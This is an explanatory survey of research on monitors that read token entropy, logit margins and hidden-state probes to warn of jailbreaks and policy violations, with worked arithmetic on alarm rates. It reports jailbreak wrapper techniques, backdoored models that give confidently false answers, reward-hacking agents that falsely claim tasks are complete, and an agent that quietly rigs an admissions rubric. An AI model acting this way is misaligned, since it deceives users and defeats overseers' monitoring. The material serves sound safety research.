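# Can token-level uncertainty signals warn of an impending policy violation?

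## What a warning signal reads and what counts as a warning

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, the model computes a score for every possible next token. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the model and can read these scores, and often the model's internal calculations too. It combines them into a single number and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. If the scores or internal calculations shift before a model breaks a rule, a monitor could stop the output before a user sees a harmful passage, or before an agent (a model that acts through software tools) sends an email or deletes a file.

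Token-level uncertainty signals are appealing partly because they need little extra computation. The model already computes the numbers as it generates text, whereas the usual alternative is to have a second model read the output. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* that Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, needs a good deal of generated text to work, so the harmful passage may already be on the screen by then.

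The same measurements also change for harmless reasons. A policy violation, or breach, is an output or action that breaks a rule the model was supposed to follow. Effort, meaning work on a hard or contested task, also leads to spread-out predictions, longer reasoning and extra steps. A useful warning signal has to respond to a breach but not to effort.

### From logits to signals

The raw score a model gives each candidate token is a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

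p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the same logits give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Token entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are at one position:

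H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. That maximum is ln V, or about 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000. In the three-token example, halving the temperature cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats, so an alarm threshold tuned at one temperature may not work at another.

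Token entropy is very uneven in practice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it across more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition mathematics. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The high values clustered on words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning could branch, and the low ones on word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced scores more than lowering it everywhere else, so the uncertainty at those positions seems to be useful. This complicates monitoring, because high entropy is routine in competent reasoning, occurring at about one token in five.

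Log-probability is computed for the token the model wrote. Its negative, −ln p(y) for a written token y, is often called surprise, and entropy is the average surprise expected before the model draws a token. The two can differ sharply at a single position. If a model puts probability 0.97 on one token but draws another whose probability was 0.01, the entropy is low but the surprise is 4.6 nats.

The top-two margin is even simpler. It is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, p(1) − p(2). A value near zero means the two tokens are almost equally likely, while a value near one means the top token has nearly all the probability.

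All three signals give one number per token, and a monitor has to summarise these numbers. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compute the peak entropy, the mean over the whole output and the mean over the first 20 tokens, among other summaries. In a 500-token response, one token split evenly between two options raises the mean entropy by only 0.0014 nats, so an average can hide the moment when a model switched from refusing to complying. A peak preserves that moment, but it can also reflect harmless uncertainty over words such as "however".

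Further inside the model sit the hidden states, also called activations: the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each of these vectors has 4,096 entries, and there are 32 layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from such a vector. In its usual linear form it computes

s = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

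where h is the hidden state, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and s a score between 0 and 1. The weights come from labelled examples, say hidden states from responses that broke a rule and from responses that did not. Goel and colleagues keep the probe linear on purpose. A more flexible classifier could score well by finding complicated boundaries that correspond to nothing simple in the model, whereas a linear one succeeds only if the property lies along a single direction in the hidden states. Even so, a probe picks up whatever separates its training examples, and that may be topic or length as easily as wrongdoing.

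*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) orders these observations in a chain, from the model's components to its hidden states, then its next-token distribution, and finally the meaning of its text. Each stage determines the next, and information can be lost at each step. A hidden state may therefore contain a distinction that is missing from the next-token probabilities, though a probe still has to find it.

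### What entropy leaves out

Suppose a user asks for something the model's rules forbid, and consider the first token of the reply. (Real models split "I can't" into several tokens; treating it as one keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Top-two margin | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" 0.50, "I can't" 0.50 | 0.693 nats | 0 | whether the model obeys the rule |
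| "Sure" 0.50, "Certainly" 0.50 | 0.693 nats | 0 | wording |
| "Sure" 0.97, three other tokens 0.01 each | about 0.17 nats | 0.96 | possibly a breach, with hardly any competition |

Both even splits have an entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but only the split between "Sure" and "I can't" is a conflict over a rule. The lopsided distribution has an entropy of about 0.17 nats (0.030 from the leading token and 0.138 from the other three), and it may occur at the start of a fully compliant answer to a dangerous request.

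Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the candidate tokens, not on which tokens they are. The same is true of the top-two margin. The strongest possible two-way conflict between obeying and refusing has an entropy of 0.693 nats, barely above the 0.672 nats that a fifth of the mathematics tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample exceeded.

Some methods take meaning into account. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) contrasts token entropy, which needs only one generation and is computed entirely in token space, with semantic methods, which compare the meanings of several generations. Grouping by meaning would put "Sure" and "Certainly" in one class, so a split between them would not count as uncertainty, and would keep "Sure" and "I can't" apart. The extra sampling makes this hard to do in a real-time monitor. The compliance–refusal margin, which Park,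 Park and colleagues (2026) track in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, takes less computation. It is the mean logit of compliance words minus the mean logit of refusal words. But if "Sure" has 0.97 of the probability, neither approach will show a conflict between complying and refusing.

### Conflict or confidence

One hypothesis is that a model becomes less certain before a violation because the rule and the request conflict. Safety training makes refusals near-automatic, while a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around that training, pushes the model to comply. This conflict would spread probability across more possible next tokens. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for this. It ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four safety-trained models and found lower entropy in safe refusals than in harmful responses for all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, mean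 entropy was 0.477 nats per token in safe responses and 1.161 in harmful ones.

The gap is large, but it supports the hypothesis less firmly than its size suggests. These are averages over whole responses, so most of the harmful figure comes from tokens written after the breach had begun. Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to learned templates. A harmless poem or travel plan would presumably also have higher entropy than a stock apology, so part of the gap may simply reflect the difference between formulaic and freshly composed text.

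Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, look at a more promising place, the first token of the reply. After a benign prompt, one or two candidates usually hold most of the probability. After an attack, the probability is spread over more candidates and the entropy is higher. This signal arrives early enough to act on, but the comparison is between attacks and ordinary requests, and attacks are unusual text. Rubenbauer and colleagues give two reasons to expect uncertainty: the prompt conflicts with the model's safety training, and it leads to token sequences with little precedent in the training data. The second reason would also apply to a strange but innocent request. Rubenbauer and colleagues also infer that models without special safety training should show no rise in uncertainty, which could help tell the two causes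 apart.

The rival hypothesis is that a model writes confidently when it is already set to break the rule. This need not involve any deliberation. Fine-tuning, a hidden trigger or a persuasive context may already have moved nearly all the probability onto the forbidden continuation, leaving little uncertainty to measure.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in models with backdoors, meaning they were trained to show a behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. One version of Qwen2.5-72B answered factual yes/no questions correctly until the message contained a female name, and then gave the opposite answer. Three signals barely separated the false answers from the correct ones: the average probability of the tokens the model wrote, its rating of how likely the answer was to be true, and its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer.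 All three scored between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. The model's mean confidence that its false answers were true was 0.87. This was the extreme case, and other backdoored models in the experiment were less confident in their false answers. A false answer to a factual question is also only a stand-in for a policy violation.

Work on factual error suggests the same. *HACK* (2025) documents wrong answers that models give with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, so entropy doesn't distinguish its honest refusals from its confident correct answers. If that carries over to safety, more thorough training could make an entropy monitor less informative, because every kind of well-trained behaviour would have similarly low entropy.

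Both hypotheses could easily be right about different models. It is natural to look for conflict in a safety-trained model under a jailbreak and for confidence in a model fine-tuned to misbehave. Choosing the comparison group is harder. If a violation raises entropy only as much as a difficult, legitimate task does, the signal is detecting effort. A fair test therefore compares violations with compliant work of similar difficulty, rather than comparing jailbreaks with trivia questions.

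### Where a violation begins

"Policy violation" covers different kinds of events. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors, sorts misbehaviour into safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a task but not its intent. The experiments on early warning mostly involve harmful answers, broken instructions, reward hacking and unauthorised actions by agents. For a warning, it matters whether each of these failures has an onset, the first token or action that belongs to the failure.

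Harmful answers usually have an onset, the point where the violation begins, but the evaluator must choose where to place it. In a reply that opens with "Sure" and reaches dangerous detail forty tokens later, the onset could be the agreement or the detail. Placing it at the detail adds forty tokens to every monitor's measured lead time.

Instruction violations vary more in where they begin. A response breaks a ban on a certain word when it uses that word, and breaks a 100-word limit at the 101st word. If the instruction is to include a warning label, the violation isn't certain until the response ends without one. Flattery or bias spread thinly over a whole answer may have no sensible starting point.

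Reward hacking occurs when a model optimises a proxy, such as a test score, while failing the task the proxy stands for. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) treat reward hacking in agents as an action. Their altered game environment offers moves such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task is complete, and reward hacking clearly begins when the agent makes one of these moves. They distinguish the move from the internal state that may precede it, because a model can show activity typical of reward hacking but do nothing wrong if the environment offers nothing to exploit. In that case, an alarm based on the internal state alone would be false.

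Agents can also prepare a violation through steps that each look proper. *PreAct-Bench* (Xu, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a university admissions case in which an agent publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses applicants' fit with faculty, all as steps towards favouring pre-selected candidates. The paper places the onset of the violation at the "overt exposure step", the first explicitly unethical action. This convention is workable but generous, since an informed observer might say the scheme began when the agent revised the rubric.

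### Classification, detection and warning

An alarm's value depends on when it comes relative to the onset of the failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREWARN, a protocol for scoring alarms against that onset, and separates three tasks. In response classification, the monitor judges the whole text after the model has stopped writing. In failure detection, the alarm comes after the onset, and in early warning it comes before. If a 1,000-token response turns harmful at token 400, an alarm at token 380 is a warning. An alarm at token 420 is a detection, which still spares the reader most of the harm. A verdict at token 1,000 can only keep the text from being delivered, and only if nobody has seen it yet.

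For an agent, the gap between warning and detection can matter more than you would expect from its length of forty tokens, because the agent may already have acted by the time the violation is detected. Detecting a deletion halfway through may save some files, but an email detected after it was sent can't be stopped.

These distinctions limit what many reported results can show. Mean entropy over a completed response includes the breach itself, so it is a tool for classification, not prediction, however well it separates violating responses from compliant ones. Two designs are closer to prediction. *PreAct-Bench* gives a monitor only the steps before the overt violation, and Wilhelm and Kao estimate the risk of an agent's next action from what is available at the current step. Cutting a record just before the onset still gives the monitor some help, because nobody marks that point in deployment.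 A live monitor must decide again at every step, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

### Scoring alarms when violations are rare

The most common measure of a monitor's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose two failing cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failing case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is an inverted result, meaning the signal is informative but points in the opposite direction from the one expected.

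AUROC is convenient because it requires no threshold, but without one it does not determine how many alarms a monitor will raise. When applied to whole responses, it also ignores when the alarms occur, so a monitor that raises an alarm well after a failure has begun can score the same as one that raises it well before.

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases on which a monitor raises an alarm, and recall is the share of violations it catches. When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if recall is high and the false-alarm rate is low. For example, if violations occurred once in 1,000 responses, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 90 of the 100 violations in 100,000 responses. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 healthy responses, which is 999. About 8% of its alarms (90 of 1,089) would be real.

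*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go off course, does the same calculation for a monitor with measured error rates. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. In a test set where 8.1% of runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the same judge's alerts would be correct, though its AUROC would not change.

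It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per token or per sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step, which is a stricter measure than a rate per token. A monitor that wrongly flags one token in 1,000 would, if its errors were independent, raise at least one false alarm in 63% of safe 1,000-token responses. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a monitor with a low per-token rate can still raise false alarms in many responses.

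With one violation in 1,000 responses and 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% per response for half of all alarms to be real. Whether a deployment needs that depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only sends the response to a slower, better check, eleven needless checks for each real catch may be acceptable. If it cuts off the user or halts an agent mid-task, few operators would keep a monitor with that many false alarms switched on.

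## Entropy on jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak monitor can measure uncertainty in the prompt, before the model replies, or in the first words of the reply. SENTRY, a pipeline by Rubenbauer and colleagues, uses the reply. It computes one score from the first ten tokens and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Weighting uncertainty by relevance

SENTRY's score, TokenSAR, comes from work on factual errors in question answering. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observed that a few words carry most of an answer's meaning, while much of the measured uncertainty comes from the other words. For example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume might answer "density of an object" with the most uncertainty on "of", even though only "density" matters.

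TokenSAR gives such words less weight. It deletes each token in turn and compares the sentence with and without it. The relevance of token i is

R(i) = 1 − |g(s, s without token i)|

where g is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights w(i) that sum to one, and the score is

TokenSAR = Σ w(i) × (−ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability of the token the model wrote. Suppose the four tokens of "density of an object" have surprises of 0.1, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 nats and weights of 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. The plain average is 0.725, but TokenSAR is only 0.255, because the large surprise at "of" hardly counts.

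Rubenbauer and colleagues call this predictive entropy, but strictly it is the surprisal of the generated token. SENTRY always generates the most likely token, so a high score means that even that token had a modest probability. A score of 0.15 means a typical probability of about 86% per token, and a score of 0.44 means about 64%.

The pipeline originally read 250 tokens. On Llama-3-8B, this gave average scores of 0.13 for benign prompts, 0.11 for openly harmful ones and 0.45 for jailbreaks. With ten tokens, the scores were 0.15, 0.12 and 0.44, so the extra 240 tokens added almost nothing. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not go below ten tokens because their method of labelling successful attacks did not work on shorter replies. The signal may well appear sooner.

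After ten tokens, a model has usually agreed to help but not yet given any dangerous detail, so the alarm is an advance warning only if we count the violation as starting with that detail.

### How far the prompts separate

The main experiment used 50 benign prompts, 50 harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks on eight open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 generated the benign prompts, and the harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection. Each jailbreak put a different harmful request inside a fixed wrapper. For most models, the wrapper combined an unrestricted persona, inserted random words, references to a cipher and a ban on refusing.

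| Model | Benign | Openly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
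| Falcon3-7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values. In six of the eight models, jailbreaks score at least about three times as high as benign prompts. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lower and upper quartiles of its jailbreak scores are both 0.81. Most of the model's replies probably began with the same ten tokens, in which case the experiment measured the same opening repeatedly.

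SENTRY sets its threshold at the 75th percentile of the benign scores. This requires no examples of attacks, but a quarter of the benign prompts used to set the threshold will raise an alarm. On Llama-3-8B, the monitor caught every successful jailbreak with a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.72, which implies about 19 false alarms among the 100 benign and openly harmful prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, recall was 0.98 but precision was 0.53, or roughly 40 false alarms per 100 prompts that were not successful attacks. Both precision figures also depend on the makeup of the test set, about a third of which was successful attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and a quarter of the rest set off the alarm, only about 0.4% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall.

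The threshold may not work on other benign prompts either. Rubenbauer and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B on 2,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations, only some of which were harmful, and counted a prompt as benign if the model didn't refuse. The benign prompts averaged 0.24, above the threshold of 0.21 from the original 50, so more than half of them would probably have raised an alarm. Some of these may have been harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse, but the result still makes it hard to agree with the researchers' claim that 50 prompts generalise fairly well.

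SENTRY did better than Llama Guard on most models, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84 against 0.63 on Llama-3-8B. However, Llama Guard had only the same ten tokens as input, and it needs more text. The comparison is a fair test of speed, but it does not show that uncertainty is better evidence once a full reply exists. TokenSAR's relevance weighting also does not always help. An unweighted average did exactly as well on Llama-2-7B and better on Vicuna.

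### What the labels describe

SENTRY's labels do describe the reply, but they count an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a short list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". This is a weak test of whether the model did anything harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied keyword matching and a stricter judge to attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, and the stricter judge counted 2.7%. Of 50 Vicuna replies examined in the paper, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

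A wrapper full of random words and talk of ciphers could easily produce such confused replies, which would have high uncertainty and no refusal phrase. This is less of a worry for Llama-3-8B, because Rubenbauer and colleagues read the replies when choosing the wrapper and judged 47 of 50 attacks successful. They concede that keyword matching works poorly for Mistral and Vicuna.

A larger problem is that the experiment has hardly any failed attacks to compare with the successful ones. Within each model, the wrapper worked on at least 94% of requests or on none, so the experiment compares jailbreaks that mostly succeeded with prompts that had no wrapper. A harmless request in the same wrapper would have been a useful control. If a request for a cake recipe, wrapped in a persona, a cipher and random colour words, also scored 0.44, the monitor would be detecting the wrapper.

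Falcon3 refused every jailbreak, and its average score on them was 0.09, lower than on benign prompts. So a strange prompt does not always raise the score. But stock refusals have low uncertainty anyway, so this result does not show whether the score rises when a model gives a normal answer to a strange prompt.

Rubenbauer and colleagues expected uncertainty to rise because jailbreaks conflict with safety training, so models without that training should show no rise. Vicuna, which has little safety training, fits this prediction, but Mistral complied with 62% of the openly harmful requests, by the keyword count, and its score still rose from 0.14 to 0.59 when the wrapper was added. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% and its score also rose sharply, although a reasoning model's first ten tokens are often a preamble in which no refusal would appear yet. The labels are too rough for this evidence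 to be decisive, but on balance it suggests that uncertainty rises because the text is strange rather than because the request conflicts with safety training.

### Reading entropy between the layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal in the prompt. They used the logit lens, a technique for reading a next-token prediction out of the middle of a model. A model normally produces logits by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix, called the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier hidden state:

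z(ℓ, t) = W × h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t, and W is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the result into probabilities, from which we calculate the entropy. Calculating it at every position in the prompt gives a series of entropies for each layer and takes a single pass through the model.

These intermediate predictions are only approximate. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave implausible predictions on several models and systematically favoured some tokens over others. Their tuned lens corrects this with a learned adjustment at each layer. Nikolenko and colleagues used the uncorrected logit lens, so their middle-layer entropies are better treated as a measurement of the hidden state than as the model's actual uncertainty.

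They compared summaries of the entropy level, such as its mean and spread, with three measures of its trend across the prompt:

- **Kendall's τ** takes every pair of positions and subtracts the share in which entropy falls from the share in which it rises.
- **Spearman's ρ** is the correlation between the rank of each entropy value and its position.
- **Monotonicity** is the fraction of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

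For the series 5, 4, 4.5, 3, entropy falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so Kendall's τ is −0.67. Spearman's ρ is −0.8, and two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Doubling every entropy value would not change any of these three measures, so they are easier to compare across models than mean entropy.

Nikolenko and colleagues ran the measures on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, using three collections of harmful requests and two of ordinary benign prompts. The table gives AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through each model, averaged over the harmful collections. In the "look-alike" columns, the ordinary benign prompts are replaced by harmless ones from JailbreakBench on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

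| Model | Monotonicity, ordinary | Monotonicity, look-alike | Kendall's τ, ordinary | Kendall's τ, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.798 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 | 0.752 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 | 0.796 | 0.320 |

The trend measures distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones well, and Spearman's ρ stays within 0.01 of Kendall's τ. However, entropy tends to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma, so someone building a monitor would need labelled examples to know whether a rise or a fall indicates a harmful prompt.

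Nikolenko and colleagues report that the mean and variance of entropy carry little signal, but this holds only for some models and layers. At the same depth, on one pair of collections, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma, but 0.889 on Qwen3. At the last layer, averaged over all the ordinary pairs, mean entropy reached 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3. The standard deviation also varied between models in the middle layers, at 0.638 on Llama, 0.585 on Gemma and 0.939 on Qwen3.

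The advantage of the middle layers also varies by model. The AUROC of Kendall's τ fell from 0.796 at the chosen middle layer to 0.458 at the last layer on Gemma, from 0.798 to 0.718 on Llama, and only from 0.752 to 0.743 on Qwen3. Monotonicity on Llama had already reached 0.931 by layer 4 of 32. Such a strong signal so early could reflect fairly simple properties of the text.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

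On the look-alike prompts, every average in the table drops below 0.5. Complete overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so overlap alone can't explain the lower scores. Nikolenko and colleagues nevertheless attribute them to overlap, since harmless prompts on sensitive subjects resemble harmful ones. When they compared the look-alikes with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, monotonicity on Llama had an AUROC of 0.090, so the harmless prompt looked more harmful in 91% of pairs. Some property other than harm must be producing this inverted result.

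Prompt length is a plausible confound. The first few tokens are hard to predict because there is little context, and they make up a larger share of a short prompt. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are single sentences, while StrongREJECT's requests tend to be longer. Nikolenko and colleagues list prompt length among the influences on entropy, but leave a comparison with length and topic baselines to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, an AUROC of 0.941 can't be read as evidence that the model has detected harmful intent.

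The choice of models is also evidence against conflict with safety training as the explanation. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which their developers had trained to continue text, not to refuse requests. Llama still matched Qwen3, which was further trained as an assistant. Entropy also varies with the type of task. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025) used entropy across layers to tell whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or identifying its subject, with AUROCs of about 0.95 to 0.98. If entropy distinguishes these harmless tasks so well, it will probably also distinguish many sets of prompts that differ in style.

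### An unusual prompt or a coming breach

Nikolenko and colleagues label only the prompt and say that attack success is outside the scope of their work. Their harmful prompts are largely direct requests, which a safety-trained model would usually refuse. A monitor that flagged all of them might filter harmful requests well and still be useless for predicting which ones the model will answer.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a score that detects harmful intent also predicts which attacks will succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals, wrote a plain and a wrapped version of each, and recorded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses. Wrapping raised the share of harmful goals that produced harmful text from 5% to 27%. The score is computed from the model's attention (how strongly it draws on different parts of the prompt) and was trained to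 recognise harmful intent. On the wrapped prompts, it separated harmful from benign goals with an AUROC of 0.803. Among the wrapped harmful prompts, however, its AUROC for identifying the attacks that worked was 0.220.

So the successful attacks tended to look safer than the failed ones. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, a filter using this score blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. One likely reason is that a wrapper works partly by hiding the features that make a request look harmful. Only 27 attacks succeeded, but the AUROC was the same with a second automated judge, which counted 14 successes.

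This score measures attention, so the inversion need not carry over to entropy. The closest test to entropy in the same work used perplexity, which rises with the average surprise of the tokens in a prompt. On 350 jailbreak prompts from another collection, 133 of them successful, perplexity predicted success with an AUROC of 0.487, no better than chance. How unusual a prompt was did not help predict whether the attack would work.

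When a model samples its replies, no signal in the prompt can fully predict whether it will comply. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. For half of the requests, the stricter judge counted at least one of the 100 replies as a success. A prompt score would have been the same for all 100 replies to a request, so it could at best have estimated how often the model would comply.

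The reply could be more informative than the prompt, because by then the model has started to commit to complying or refusing. SENTRY measures uncertainty in the reply, but its test has too few failed attacks to show whether uncertainty rises with compliance or just with the jailbreak wrapper. Park and colleagues did compare successful and failed jailbreaks, using the compliance–refusal margin, which favoured compliance in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks and 49.7% of failed ones.

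## The balance of compliance and refusal in the logits

Unlike entropy, the compliance–refusal margin can distinguish confident compliance from confident refusal. Park and colleagues' procedure, Temporal Logit Observability, tracks this margin token by token through a reply. They designed it mainly to describe how jailbreaks unfold, but they also used it to stop replies early.

### From two word lists to a trajectory

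The procedure starts with two fixed lists of English words and phrases. The refusal list has 26 entries, including "I can't", "Sorry", "policy" and "illegal". The compliance list has 21, including "Sure", "Here's", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". It then splits each entry into tokens and pools each list's tokens without regard to order, so "Step 1" contributes "Step" and "1" separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens.

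At each step t, the procedure averages the ten highest logits from each list and takes the difference:

S(t) = C(t) − R(t)

Here C(t) is the compliance average and R(t) is the refusal average. A positive margin means the compliance words have the higher average. If each list had only two logits, say 8.0 and 6.0 for compliance and 6.5 and 5.1 for refusal, the averages would be 7.0 and 5.8 and the margin would be 1.2.

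These invented margins show how an attack that fails might differ from one that succeeds:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Successful attack | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Step 0 is the end of the prompt. S(0) and S(1) are equal because both come from the logits that follow the last prompt token. The mean over the first five tokens is −0.40 for the failed attack and 1.38 for the successful one.

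The crossing time is the first step, from step 1 onwards, at which the margin is negative. The failed attack crosses at step 3. The successful one has not crossed by step 5 and may never cross. The proposed indicator of a breach is therefore a refusal that comes late or not at all. If the failed attack's margin also averages below zero over the whole reply, it counts as a sign reversal, because it started positive.

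Raw margins are hard to compare between models. For harmless requests in one attack format, S(0) averaged 12.5 on Qwen and 3.1 on Mistral. Park and colleagues therefore rescale each measure against two reference groups:

RP = (M_success − M_harmful) / (M_benign − M_harmful)

M is the average of a measure such as S(0) or the mean margin, taken over successful attacks, all harmful requests under that attack, or harmless requests in the same attack format. A relative position (RP) of 0 means that successful attacks have the same average as all harmful requests, and 1 means that they have the same average as harmless ones. For Llama in that same format, the mean margin was −0.11 for harmful requests and 0.72 for harmless ones. The RP was 0.84, which implies that successful attacks averaged about 0.59.

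RP helps compare attacks after the fact. That attack succeeded about equally often on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but the RP of the mean margin was 0.84 on Llama and only 0.31 on Qwen. RP can't help a live monitor, though, because calculating it requires knowing which attacks succeeded and gives one value for a whole group of replies.

### How well the margin predicts success

The experiment tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2) against three kinds of attack. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, DeepInception wraps it in a fictional template, and multi-turn context manipulation leads up to it with three softening messages. Each combination of model and attack had 60 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones in the same format. Llama Guard judged the replies to 285 of the 720 harmful requests (39.6%) to be harmful.

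The table gives AUROCs for telling successful attacks from failed ones, first with all 720 replies pooled and then averaged over the 12 combinations.

| Signal | Pooled | Average within combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before generation, S(0) | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Mean margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Keyword check for refusals | 0.748 | 0.702 |

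A logistic regression trained on 13 features of the trajectory reached 0.826 on the pooled replies. Those features include the lowest and highest margins in the whole reply, so the regression can only classify a finished response. Crossing time can also come late, because a monitor can't detect a crossing at token 42 until the model reaches that token. Of the signals in the table, only S(0) and the five-token mean are always available near the start.

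Crossing time scores 0.784 when replies are pooled across models and attacks, but averages 0.679 when replies are compared only within the same model and attack. Part of the pooled score therefore comes from telling these combinations apart. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues scored each signal in whichever direction worked better for each combination. Someone monitoring a new attack would not know which direction to choose.

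Results also vary widely by model. The mean margin over the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.943 on Llama but 0.551 on Qwen. For the first five tokens under GCG, the AUROC was 0.964 on Llama and 0.550 on Qwen, although only five of the GCG attacks on Llama succeeded.

Sign reversals occurred in 40.0% of failed attacks and 7.7% of successful ones. A reversal is therefore good evidence that an attack has failed. Its absence is much weaker evidence of a breach, because 60% of failed attacks had no reversal either. About half of the replies without a reversal were breaches, compared with 39.6% of all replies.

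The success labels are uncertain. Two human raters reviewed 240 replies and called 108 ambiguous. On the other 132, Llama Guard agreed with the raters 102 times. Crossing time had an AUROC of 0.804 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.734 with HarmBench's classifier, so differences of a few hundredths between signals don't mean much.

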